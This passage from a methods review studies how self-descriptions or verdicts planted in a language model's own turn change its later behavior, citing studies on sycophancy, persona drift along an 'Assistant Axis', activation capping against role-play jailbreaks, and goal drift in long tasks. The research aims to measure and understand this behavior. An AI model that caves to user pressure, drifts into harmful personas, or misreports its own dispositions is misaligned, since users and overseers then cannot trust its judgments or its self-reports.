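Khullar and colleagues also designed a multiple-choice control for the presence of a planted answer. The model rates every option, chooses one and rates them all again. If planting any option raises its rating by the same amount, the model is just anchoring on whatever appears in its turn, but a larger rise for the option it chose means that the choice itself matters. A self-description experiment could copy this by planting both the description the model gives unprompted and its opposite, then checking whether they move behavior equally far from the neutral condition.

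### Why placement and explicit attribution can differ

Khullar and colleagues also tested explicit attribution. They kept an insecure patch in the user's turn and either told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Placing the model's own patch in its own turn had a much larger effect.

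This doesn't necessarily conflict with the GPT-4o result, where the word "your" seemed to matter a great deal, because the tasks were different. "Your previous answer was 3" supplies an answer that the model can repeat. With "you wrote this patch", the model would have to infer that it should rate the patch leniently, and apparently it mostly doesn't.

Explicit attribution is also a claim by someone else, so a model can discount it like any doubtful statement from a user. Training against sycophancy may encourage this. When the text is in the assistant's own turn, there is no user claim to reject, though the model may still treat the words as out of character.

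An experimenter needs two controls for attribution. The first varies whom the user's message names as the source of the description. One version could say "Earlier, you described yourself as careful with figures", and others could attribute the same description to another assistant. The second control varies whether the description appears in the user's turn or the model's. The sentence has to be the same in both turns, but "I am careful with figures" would describe the user if it moved to the user's turn. "The assistant is careful with figures" keeps its meaning in either turn. Assistants seldom talk about themselves that way, though, so the experimenter should keep the first-person version as a separate condition.

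The effect of placement is then a difference between two differences:

[P(catch | "careful", assistant's turn) − P(catch | "careless", assistant's turn)] − [P(catch | "careful", user's turn) − P(catch | "careless", user's turn)]

Suppose the catch rates are 65% and 50% in the assistant's turn, and 60% and 51% in the user's turn. The gaps are 15 and 9 points, so placement accounts for 6 points. An experimenter who tested only the assistant's turn would have attributed all 15 points to self-description. But with 200 runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of that 6-point difference is about 7 points, so this control needs far more runs than the basic comparison.

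### Checking for a change of character

The line "I am careless with figures" might suggest a different speaker, such as a character in a comic story about an incompetent accountant, rather than the usual assistant with a bad habit. The model would then miss the duplicate because it was playing that character.

The rival explanation, that the self-description makes the model change character, is hard to separate from the effect under study. If a self-description works as evidence about the speaker, a change of character is an extreme version of the same effect. The control can therefore rule out only a complete change of character.

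The easiest check is to ask unrelated questions in separate copies of the conversation, so that the answers don't affect the main task. If a model with "careless" planted as its self-description also gives itself a human name, it has probably taken on a different character. This check works with any model. With open-weight models, an experimenter can also examine activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token.

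Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a suitable measure. They instructed three open-weight models to play 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a ghost, and recorded the average activations while the models answered a set of questions. They did the same for the models' default behavior. The axis is the difference between the two:

Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation across the role-played characters

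Projecting a reply's activations onto this direction gives a number that is high when the model is in its usual assistant character and low when it is playing someone else. Moving the activations along this direction also changes the model's behavior. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, its answer was "Qwen". When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, the answer became Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

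After planting a self-description, the experimenter would measure only the tokens that the model generates during the expense task, since the planted tokens differ by design. Ordinary replies and replies under role-play instructions would provide reference points. If replies after "careless" stay in the ordinary range while the catch rate falls, a wholesale switch of character is unlikely. A small shift would not prove a switch, because "careless" may move the measurement a little through its meaning alone. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with traits instead of characters, "conscientious" and "methodical" fell at the assistant-like end of the main dimension.

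A stronger test would stop the model from moving along the axis at all. Lu and colleagues call their method for this activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis direction (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the lowest value allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on standard benchmarks. If "careless" still lowers the catch rate with capping on, movement away from the assistant along this axis cannot explain much of the effect.

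The measure shows how far the model is from the assistant, but not which character it has adopted. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, though "demon" led to more harmful replies. Across many role-play prompts, the position after one turn correlated only moderately with harmful replies in the next (r = 0.39 to 0.52).

The choice of task is a bigger problem. The latest user message largely predicted a reply's position on the axis, and well-defined practical tasks kept models near the assistant end. Listing expenses is such a task, so it might return the model to its usual character whatever sentence was planted. The experimenter should also measure a more open-ended reply, such as advice to a friend about money.

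Movement along the axis can also be incidental. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses a similar axis, compares each internal feature with random directions that overlap the axis equally, and counts only the extra movement. The paper studies features rather than planted sentences, but neutral prefills could serve as a comparable reference in a self-description experiment. The axis should also come from the language of the experiment. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the assistant's direction had a similarity to the English axis of 0.73 in the best-resourced languages and 0.60 in the least-resourced, where 1 means identical.

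A change of character can also affect whether the model treats text as its own. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B summarize news articles as 22 different characters, then asked the default assistant whether it had written the summaries. The farther a character's activations were from the assistant's, the less often the assistant answered yes (r = −0.88). A planted sentence in a voice unlike the assistant's may therefore have no effect because the model doesn't treat it as its own, and an experimenter could mistake this for evidence that the model's character is stable.

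No published study appears to have tracked the Assistant Axis after planting a single self-description. Lu and colleagues prefilled openings such as "I would describe myself as", but in base models, which have not had chat training. They moved the activations and recorded how the models finished the sentence, so the self-description was the outcome rather than the cause. They mention that future work could use prefills to draw out more characters. For informal exploration, Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offer an online demo that shows a model's position on the axis during a chat.

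In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) came closest to the missing experiment. They prefilled Qwen 3 32B with a whole conversation in which the model comes to describe itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the activations stored from the assistant's turns by about 15% along the axis. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always described itself as a "ghost in the machine" without the shift and as a "language model" with it. On 12 further questions, the shift lowered the model's score from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9 on a measure of how far it had left its assistant character.

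This suggests that placement can matter more than explicit attribution partly because text planted in the assistant's turn leaves activations about the speaker's character, which later replies draw on. Beckmann and Butlin found that during the user's turns, the same axis seems to represent the user instead. They call both results preliminary. Their prefilled conversation also included the user's messages, which encouraged the claims of consciousness, so the result cannot show how much any one self-description contributed. Planting a single sentence and editing only the activations stored at its tokens would test that directly.

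## Measuring the later behavior and calculating the effect

A planted sentence can change how probable an answer is, which answer the model gives, whether it answers at all, and what it does over a long task. Measures of these effects can give different results, so the experimenter should choose the main measure before running the experiment.

### Four outcome measures

The log-odds of the model's answer are the most sensitive measure. If the later task ends in a choice between two words, software for open-weight models can provide the probability of each word without sampling. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other, so an even chance is 0 and a 73% chance is about 1. Changes near 0% or 100% are easier to see in log-odds than in percentages. For example, a move from 98% to 99% is only one percentage point, but it halves the chance of the other answer.

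The word a model is most likely to give immediately may not be the answer it reaches in a full reply. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured how strongly a user's disagreement pushes models to abandon a planted verdict on a factual claim, using both the probabilities of the verdict words and sampled replies. Across individual claims, the two measures correlated at 0.92 for OLMo-3 7B Instruct but only 0.52 for OLMo-3 7B Think, a reasoning model that they tested with its reasoning section left empty.

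To measure sampled choices, the experimenter runs the task many times and counts the answers. This works with closed models and measures what a user would see, but the answer format can distort the result. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether eleven closed models changed an earlier moral judgment under pressure from a user. One format asked either "was the action wrong?" or "was the action acceptable?", and a consistent model answers yes to exactly one of these. Under pressure, the models often shifted toward "no" on both questions. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two yes rates together fell by as much as 26 points. An experimenter who asks only "Would you take this gamble?" could mistake such a shift for caution. Asking "Would you turn this gamble down?" equally often cancels much of it.

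The reasoning setting can matter even more than the format. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained on correct advice even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan did not plant self-descriptions, but their effect could easily depend on the reasoning setting in the same way. An experimenter who finds no effect with reasoning on should repeat the test with it off. Likewise, an effect found in one-word answers may disappear when the model reasons first.

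The refusal rate is the obvious outcome to measure after planting a statement like "I have no restrictions on topics." It also matters in every other experiment, because refusals determine which replies the experimenter can score.

Actions in multi-step tasks are the outcome closest to real use, but they are the slowest to collect, since a task of fifty steps may yield only one usable yes or no. In the expenses example, the experimenter could give the model a folder of receipts and a payment tool, then log whether it opened both copies of the duplicate before paying. Long tasks are still worth running because single-turn tests can miss behavior that appears in them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did extremely well on single-turn benchmarks, but many drifted from their goals in long tasks when the context pushed them that way.

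### Keeping the statement's words out of the outcome

After a planted "I double-check everything," the model may mention double-checking only because it is repeating the phrase. The outcome measured should therefore be something the model can achieve without using any of the planted words, such as a correct total.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows how wording shared between a description and a test can determine the result. The study reran classic psychology experiments on language models, some of them with a one-sentence personality description in the system prompt rather than in a prefill. The agreeable description included valuing "group harmony", and the disagreeable one included being "comfortable disagreeing with others". In one test, a scripted peer made a costly request, in some cases after doing the model a favor. The agreeable model complied 100% of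 the time and the disagreeable one about 0%, with or without the favor. The description almost entirely determined the answer, so the favor could make no difference. Bose therefore treats the personality results as effects of two particular sentences rather than of agreeableness.

Another of Bose's tests is more informative because its outcome was unrelated to agreeing. The model chose between a sure option and a gamble. It took the sure option nearly every time without a personality description, but only about half the time with the disagreeable description. Repeated words can't easily explain this difference, but the test used only one scenario in each of its two versions, and the word "skeptical" may simply have disrupted the model's usual choice.

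### Testing at several delays

People who rely on a chatbot's account of itself usually care about the rest of the conversation, not just the next turn, so the experiment should test the model's behavior at several points after the planted sentence.

Evidence on other kinds of text suggests that some effects last. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) studied conversations in which a user's personal disclosures peaked at turn 7 and then returned to a low level. Of 38 differences in the models' behavior at turn 7, 30 were still statistically clear at turn 11, after a slow decline. *ContextEcho* (2026) inserted a four-turn reminder of the assistant's persona into long coding sessions. The reminder raised scores by 0.91 points more than unrelated text of the same shape did, and this advantage did not fade with distance. The unrelated text raised scores by 0.35 to 0.62 points over no insertion, which is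 another reason to include a neutral-text control.

When measuring decay, effects that look large at the first delay are partly due to chance, so they will shrink on a second measurement even if nothing has faded. *Beyond Small Talk* avoided this by identifying the initial effects in one group and estimating their decline in another. The set of usable cases can also change with the delay. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tracked how long an outdated statement continues to influence a model's answers. Its sample fell from 727 cases at the moment of the update to 334 four turns later, so, as the paper notes, its curve does not follow a fixed set of cases.

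*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested models 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 turns after the insertion, which is a sensible schedule. But it ran only five trials for each combination of model, inserted text and delay. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of about 50%, so measuring a decay curve for planted self-descriptions would take far more trials.

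How quickly the effect decays also depends on who writes the replies between the planted self-description and the measurement. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) argues that a prompt's direct trace in the model fades as text accumulates, and that whatever persists is plausibly carried by the generated text. Fixed replies, which the experimenter needs anyway for an intervening task, prevent the model's own replies from carrying the effect. Comparing this with a second version in which the model writes its own replies would show how much of a lasting effect those replies carry.

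### Refusals that differ between conditions

Random assignment makes two groups of runs comparable, but dropping the refusals can undo this. If one statement makes the model refuse more often, the remaining replies no longer come from comparable runs.

Bose's study, for example, tested for favoritism toward one's own group with a task that involved dividing points between members of two groups, defined by their taste in paintings. When the prompt named the experiment, the model gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8% of the time with no personality description, 2.5% with the agreeable one and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. Each favoritism score therefore came from a differently filtered set of replies, and Bose treats the refusals as the main finding. Bose nearly missed them because the scoring program did not recognize their curly apostrophes and logged them as formatting errors.

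An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. An experimenter runs a gambling task 200 times after planting "I am cautious" and 200 times after planting "I am bold". The cautious model refuses 48 times and takes the risky option in 61 of the other 152 runs, or 40%. The bold model refuses 4 times and takes the risky option in 102 of the other 196, or 52%. The apparent difference is 12 points. Counting all 48 cautious refusals as risky choices would raise the cautious rate to 54.5%, and counting none of them as risky would lower it to 30.5%. The same method puts the bold rate between 51% and 53%. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from −3.5 to +22.5 points, so even its direction is uncertain.

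Huang and Zhang ran the same kind of worst-case check on replies they could not score, and their main results for constrained answer formats kept the same sign. Another solution is to count every run and treat a refusal as not taking the risky option. The rates of taking the risky option are then 30.5% and 51%. That comparison is valid, but it combines the effect on whether the model refuses with the effect on what it chooses when it answers, so the refusal rates should be reported beside it.

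### A measurement that differs by one token

Armstrong made the cleanest measurement of self-conditioning so far by planting a "Yes" or "No" between two questions. The questions covered 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, with six questions for each. Pairing the six questions in both orders gave 3,600 question pairs in total. Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the main version, Armstrong told the models to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey.

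The outcome is the coupling between the two questions:

κ = ln[P(Yes | planted Yes) / P(No | planted Yes)] − ln[P(Yes | planted No) / P(No | planted No)]

Suppose the model answers "Yes" to the second question with probability 0.60 after a planted "Yes" and 0.45 after a planted "No". The log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 and ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20, so the coupling, which is the difference between them, is about 0.61. A positive coupling means that the model is more likely to answer "Yes" after a planted "Yes" than after a planted "No". A coupling of 0.61 would raise a probability of 0.98 only to 0.99, so anyone reporting a coupling should also give the change in percentage points.

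Switching the planted word changed the probability of "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models. In the other, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 71 points and every coupling was positive. That model seems to have mostly repeated the planted word. This is a weakness of the design, because the planted answer is also one of the possible later answers.

In most of the other models, the planted answer often had the opposite effect. Of the 19 instruction-tuned models, 15 had positive couplings for fewer than half of the pairs. Some negative couplings are sensible, since a respondent who calls a tomato a fruit may well deny that it is a vegetable. But the meaning of the questions can't fully explain the negative couplings, because on the same questions, 63% to 93% of couplings were positive in the three base models, compared with 44% to 52% in their instruction-tuned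 counterparts.

A planted self-description might also push behavior away from what it claims. If it does so on half the tasks, the average effect could be close to zero even though behavior changed on every task. Averaging the absolute changes, as Armstrong did for changes in probability, avoids this cancellation when the experimenter reads probabilities directly. With sampled choices, however, this method shows an effect even when there is none. At 100 runs per condition and a true rate of 50% in both, chance alone produces an average absolute difference of nearly 6 points.

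Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. At the planted word, the activations differ depending on whether the word is "Yes" or "No". Averaging this difference over many questions gives one shared direction, v, and Armstrong removed variation along it with a procedure called ablation:

h ← h − v · (⟨h, v⟩ − m)

The symbols h and ⟨h, v⟩ are defined as in activation capping, and m is the average projection in ordinary text. Applying this at every token across a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Removing a random direction instead left 75% to 106% of it in the instruction-tuned models. So in each model, a single internal direction accounts for most of the effect, across questions as different as whether chess is a sport and whether politicians are honest.

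That signal partly reflects what the model has already answered, but Armstrong concludes that it also carries part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no. In Qwen3-4B, removing it also reversed about a third of the answers to single questions with nothing planted. This general tendency doesn't fully explain the coupling, however. Armstrong measured the direction produced by planting an answer to each question alone. The more similar these directions were for two questions, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 on held-out pairs.

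Changing the system prompt can reverse the usual effect of the same planted words. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 12% of couplings were positive under the survey prompt and 81% under a prompt that called the model a helpful assistant. Armstrong compared the two prompts in six models, and in the other five the internal components that pick up the earlier answer stayed much the same. Any claim that a planted statement pushes a model in some direction should therefore be based on tests with at least two system prompts.

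Armstrong planted answers about chess and tomatoes, so the study shows that text planted in the model's own turn can influence later answers, but not that self-descriptions do. The design would be easy to adapt to self-descriptions. The user could ask "Are you careful with figures?", the experimenter would plant "Yes" or "No", and the user would then send the expense claims. The two transcripts would still differ by one token, but the outcome would no longer be a yes or a no.

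### Separating the planted verdict from the user's opinion

In a real conversation, the user's next message may also suggest how the model should behave. An experimenter who plants "I am careful" and follows it with "Great, that's what I need" can't tell which of the two raised the catch rate. Huang and Cai solve this problem for planted verdicts with a factorial design, which tests every combination of planted text and user message.

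Researchers gave models 240 short moral accounts, including one by a narrator who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They planted either "wrong" or "acceptable" as the assistant's first verdict. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the answer without naming a verdict, or made a neutral remark about returning to the question that evening, and the model gave a second verdict. The invented percentages below are the chances that the second verdict is "wrong".

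| Planted verdict | User says "wrong" | Neutral remark | User says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Acceptable | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Huang and Cai calculate three quantities from such a table:

- Commitment is half the difference that the planted verdict makes after a neutral remark: ½ × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20.
- Deference is half the difference that the user's opinion makes, averaged over the two planted verdicts: ½ × ½ × [(0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10)] = 0.25.
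- Capitulation is the extra chance of abandoning the planted verdict when the user opposes it. The model abandons either verdict 60% of the time under opposition and 30% after the neutral remark, so capitulation is 0.30.

Capitulation exceeds deference here because an opinion from the user also weakens the planted verdict's hold. When the user states an opinion, commitment is ½ × ½ × [(0.90 − 0.60) + (0.40 − 0.10)] = 0.15, compared with 0.20 after the neutral remark. The three quantities fit together exactly:

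capitulation = deference − (commitment under opinions − commitment after a neutral remark)

or 0.25 − (0.15 − 0.20) = 0.30. The neutral remark is essential because models often abandon planted verdicts without any pressure. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B did so 46% of the time.

Huang and Cai applied this design to 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. In most of them, deference and capitulation were present before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers added instruction-style data. Post-training then moved capitulation up or down by a median of only 0.11.

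Post-training did determine which accounts a model would abandon its verdict on. Hermes-3 and Meta's own Llama-3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the chance of abandoning the verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model. A result for one released model may therefore not hold for a closely related model, even on the same items.

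Commitment itself could be negative. When the user added nothing except the request for a final answer, the Instruct version of OLMo-3 7B tended to reject whichever verdict Huang and Cai had planted, while the Think version, built from the same base model, tended to keep it. These verdicts were moral judgments, not self-descriptions, but like Armstrong's negative couplings, the result shows that a model's apparent past words can move its later behavior either toward or away from what they say.

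For a self-description experiment, the rows of the table would be "I am cautious" and "I am bold", and the columns would be the user calling the assistant cautious, calling it bold, or making a neutral remark. Each cell would contain the share of risky choices.

### A worked calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. The experimenter plants one of two opposite self-descriptions in the assistant's turn, then has the model choose between a sure $50 and an even chance of $120. The outcome is the percentage of runs in which the model takes the gamble. To control for attribution, the experimenter repeats the experiment with the same content attributed to the user.

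| Source of the description | "Cautious" | "Bold" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| The user | 44% | 50% | 6 points |

The self-specific effect is the difference between these two differences, 12 − 6 = 6 points.

To find the uncertainty, the experimenter adds up the sampling variance of all four cells. With n independent trials in each cell, the standard error is

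SE = √[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.44 × 0.56 + 0.50 × 0.50) / n] = √(0.986 / n)

With 400 trials per cell, the standard error is 0.050. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side, about ±10 points, so the self-specific effect could be anywhere from −4 to +16 points. The interval for the simple 12-point difference is only ±7 points because it involves two cells instead of four. The same data can therefore show convincingly that the planted sentence affects behavior while leaving open whether self-description contributes to that effect.

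Narrowing the interval to ±4 points takes 0.986 × (1.96 / 0.04)², or about 2,400 trials per cell (9,600 in total). If the true effect is 6 points, an experiment of that size has about an 84% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. With 400 trials per cell, the chance is about 23%, so the experiment would probably miss the effect.

### Repeated runs of the same item

These sample sizes assume independent trials, but 2,400 runs of one gamble are not independent trials of how a self-description affects risk-taking. They would give a very precise estimate of the effect on that gamble and almost no information about the effect on others, because effects can differ greatly between items. When Huang and Zhang had a user state a mild opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its judgment 25.5 percentage points more often on average across 240 moral accounts, but 91.7 points more often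 on the ten where its own answers had been most divided.

Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of runs per item and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth. When every item appears in all four cells, as it should, differences in how tempting the gambles are cancel out. Only differences in the *effect* from one gamble to another still count.

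Suppose the true self-specific effect varies between gambles with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 2,400 different gambles run once in each cell, the interval is still about ±4 points. For the same number of runs, it widens to ±4.8 with 120 gambles run 20 times each, and to ±7.7 with 20 gambles run 120 times each. In the last case, the correlation between runs of the same gamble is only 0.022, but with 120 runs per gamble it produces a design effect of 3.7, so the 2,400 runs give only as much precision as about 660 independent runs. More runs of the same 20 gambles could never bring the interval below ±6.6.

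Design effects in real experiments can be much larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each and found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. With a design effect of 12.4, 13 runs of a task provide only slightly more information than one.

The simplest remedy is to calculate the self-specific effect separately for each item and treat those values as the data. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items. Alternatively, the experimenter can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the items and recalculates the effect each time. Each draw must take whole items with all their runs, as the model-comparison library *evalci* (2026) does. Armstrong resampled whole entities, so all the questions about chess,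 for example, stayed together. Paraphrases of a question should also be grouped. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question but counted each question as one independent unit. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters for one common type of standard error, which tends to be too small with fewer clusters.

Kaplan's method also includes two checks that suit this experiment. The first is a null test, which compares two separate batches from the same condition, such as "I am cautious" against "I am cautious" again. If the analysis finds a clear difference between them, there is a problem with the scoring or the standard errors. The second check is how large an effect a null result could have missed. An interval from −3 to +3 points supports the claim that any self-specific effect on these gambles is small, but one from −9 to +11 is too wide to support much of a claim.

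## Whether claims about traits change what the model does

No published study appears to plant a single claim about a trait, a rule or an identity in the assistant's turn and then count the model's later choices or refusals. There also seems to be no published refusal rate for "I have no restrictions" on its own, separate from openings that already begin to comply. Armstrong planted one-word answers about things like chess, and Beckmann and Butlin planted a whole conversation about consciousness. The other evidence is less direct and comes from studies that planted ordinary replies, let models describe themselves, changed their activations, or trained self-descriptions into their weights.

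### A planted reply with no self-description in it

The closest thing to a direct test comes from work on character training, which gives a chat model a lasting personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open-weight models to take on one of 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. Each character began as a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

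In the distillation stage, a second model played the character, and the model in training learned to prefer the second model's replies to its own. In the introspection stage, the model in training wrote 10,000 texts about its own character, such as a long biography, and held 2,000 conversations with itself, then trained on both.

To test how firmly the character held, Maiya and colleagues had the original model, before this training, answer a user's request. They put that ordinary answer in the assistant's turn, followed it with the user message "Tell me more," and had the trained model write the next reply. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters the reply came from. The F1 scores below range from 0 to 1 and fall both when the classifier misses a character and when it predicts the wrong one.

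| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The planted reply contains no claim about the speaker, only the usual tone of a helpful assistant, and models with only the first stage of training returned to that tone more often. A planted self-description could also affect the model through its tone rather than its claim, so the neutral text in a control should match it in tone as well as length.

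The scores don't show how strongly the planted reply affected the model, because Maiya and colleagues compared two amounts of training rather than runs with and without that reply. The model's character became more stable after the introspection stage, but writing about itself may not be the cause, since that stage also added conversations and more training, either of which could explain the improvement.

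Their paper also includes an outcome measure that a planted-trait experiment could use. A system prompt offers the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells it to adopt one without revealing which. The model answers an ordinary request, and a judge model infers the choice from the reply. Repeating this 25,000 times produces a ranking of about 150 traits by how readily the model adopts them. An experimenter could plant "I am careful with figures" and see whether "methodical" rises in the ranking, without asking the model to describe itself.

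A model may store a trait planted in its own turn much as it stores anyone else's. *Slot Machines* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to find where models store the traits of people mentioned in a conversation. In some conversations, the assistant and the user described themselves in separate turns. The models stored these traits in much the same way as those of third parties, and two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, didn't treat self-descriptions differently either. This makes the vocabulary control, "Auditors are careful with figures", more important. However, a model could store two claims alike and still use them differently when it acts.

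### Questionnaires and behavior in the same conversation

A model can answer a questionnaire about itself before a task, with its answers left in the transcript. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this setup with 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The self-descriptions were on-policy, meaning that the models wrote them and none were planted.

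The model completed four tasks. In a card game, it decided how many cards to flip, where each extra card could bring a gain or a loss. In a test of sycophancy, it judged a moral dilemma, saw a conflicting opinion and judged again. In a test of honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. The last task was a text version of the implicit association test, which measures how strongly someone links social groups with stereotypes.

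One questionnaire was the Big Five inventory, which measures broad traits with items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other followed the theory of planned behavior, in which attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape intentions, which then shape behavior. Its items named the task, as in "I intend to flip cards carefully". It had two versions, each asking about a different policy for the task, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. Using both versions with 27 combinations of sampling settings and system prompts gave 54 observations per model and task.

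The table gives the average correlation between a model's ratings and how closely its behavior followed the policy. The ratings measure attitude in the honesty task and intention in the other tasks. The last column shows the correlation between a model's behavior in the two kinds of session, under matched settings.

| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
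| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Without the implicit-bias task, the average correlation within a session was 0.40, close to the 0.47 that psychologists find between intentions and behavior in people. Broad traits barely predicted behavior. Even the best Big Five trait for each of the three tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The models answered the Big Five items fairly consistently, so noise in the questionnaires doesn't explain the weak correlations.

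The correlations behind these averages varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of 0.75 within a session, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −0.53, so it tended to follow a policy *less* closely when it had rated the policy more highly.

When the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The result also depended on the task. Much of the honesty correlation remained. The implicit-bias correlation was negative in both the same session and separate sessions, meaning that stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped associations. Since the separate task session didn't include the questionnaire's text, the correlations that remained must come from something the two sessions share, such as the model's training.

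### How answering the questionnaire changed behavior

The sycophancy correlation disappeared across sessions because the models' behavior changed. Their ratings stayed fairly stable between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but how often a model gave in to the conflicting opinion in one arrangement did not predict how often it did so in the other.

Several models almost never changed their moral judgment when the questionnaire was in the conversation, but changed it 75% to 100% of the time when it was absent. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 reversed almost completely. When the questionnaire asked about relying on independent judgment, 99.7% of the results within a session were at or near zero sycophancy, but they covered the whole range when it asked about deferring in cases of doubt.

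This is strong evidence that self-report text in the context can change behavior, but much weaker evidence that the self-description itself does. The transcript contained both the user's questions, which named a policy, and the model's ratings of that policy. Kocielnik and colleagues observe that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it, even though nobody tells them to. The user's questions could therefore have acted as an instruction, and the ratings may have had no effect.

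The same problem affects the correlations. Suppose models rate independent judgment highly and follow it reliably, but rate deference lower and follow it less reliably. Ratings and behavior would then rise and fall together across the two policies, even if the act of rating had no effect on behavior. Another check suggests that something like this happened with sycophancy. Within matched runs, the difference in intention between the two policies did not predict the difference in behavior (r = −0.02), although it did in the card game (r = 0.46).

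A small change would turn this into a direct test of planted self-descriptions. The experimenter would keep the user's questions fixed and fill in the ratings by hand, with "5" for strong agreement in one version and "1" for strong disagreement in the other. If models still held their positions after a planted "1", the questions would be the cause. If they gave in much more often, the ratings would matter too. As in Armstrong's experiment, the transcripts could differ by as little as one token per answer.

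Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 character descriptions to test whether a stable identity would restore the link between self-reports and behavior across sessions. The descriptions made self-reports more consistent between sessions but did not restore the link in any of the nine models that had lacked it. For honesty, the average correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. An experimenter who planted an identity and measured its effect with a second questionnaire could therefore find a clear effect even if the model's choices had not changed.

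### Trait descriptions inside the model

When a model's self-reports don't match its behavior, it is hard to tell from a prompt-based study whether the cause is the wording of the tests or how the model works internally. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, approached this with steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it processes text. Researchers can add the same direction during a questionnaire and during a task without adding words to the transcript.

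They tested four open-weight models of seven to eight billion parameters. The tasks were the card game and a similar game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. The questionnaires were the Big Five inventory and DOSPERT, which asks about willingness to take specific risks. To build most of the directions, the researchers subtracted a model's average activations for cautious text from those for risk-seeking text. They used several sources:

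- **Trait descriptions** portrayed a risk-taking person, or a Big Five profile associated with risk-taking, and mentioned neither game.
- **Task instructions** told the model how to play, for example "Flip as many cards as possible".
- **The model's own choices** needed no description. The researchers compared game situations in which the model played boldly with ones in which it played cautiously.

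Random directions also move a model's answers a little, so the researchers counted an effect only if it shifted answers the intended way and exceeded 3.5 standard deviations of the random effects. Each cell in the counts is one combination of a method of building the direction, a model and a test.

| Source of the direction | Cells with an effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
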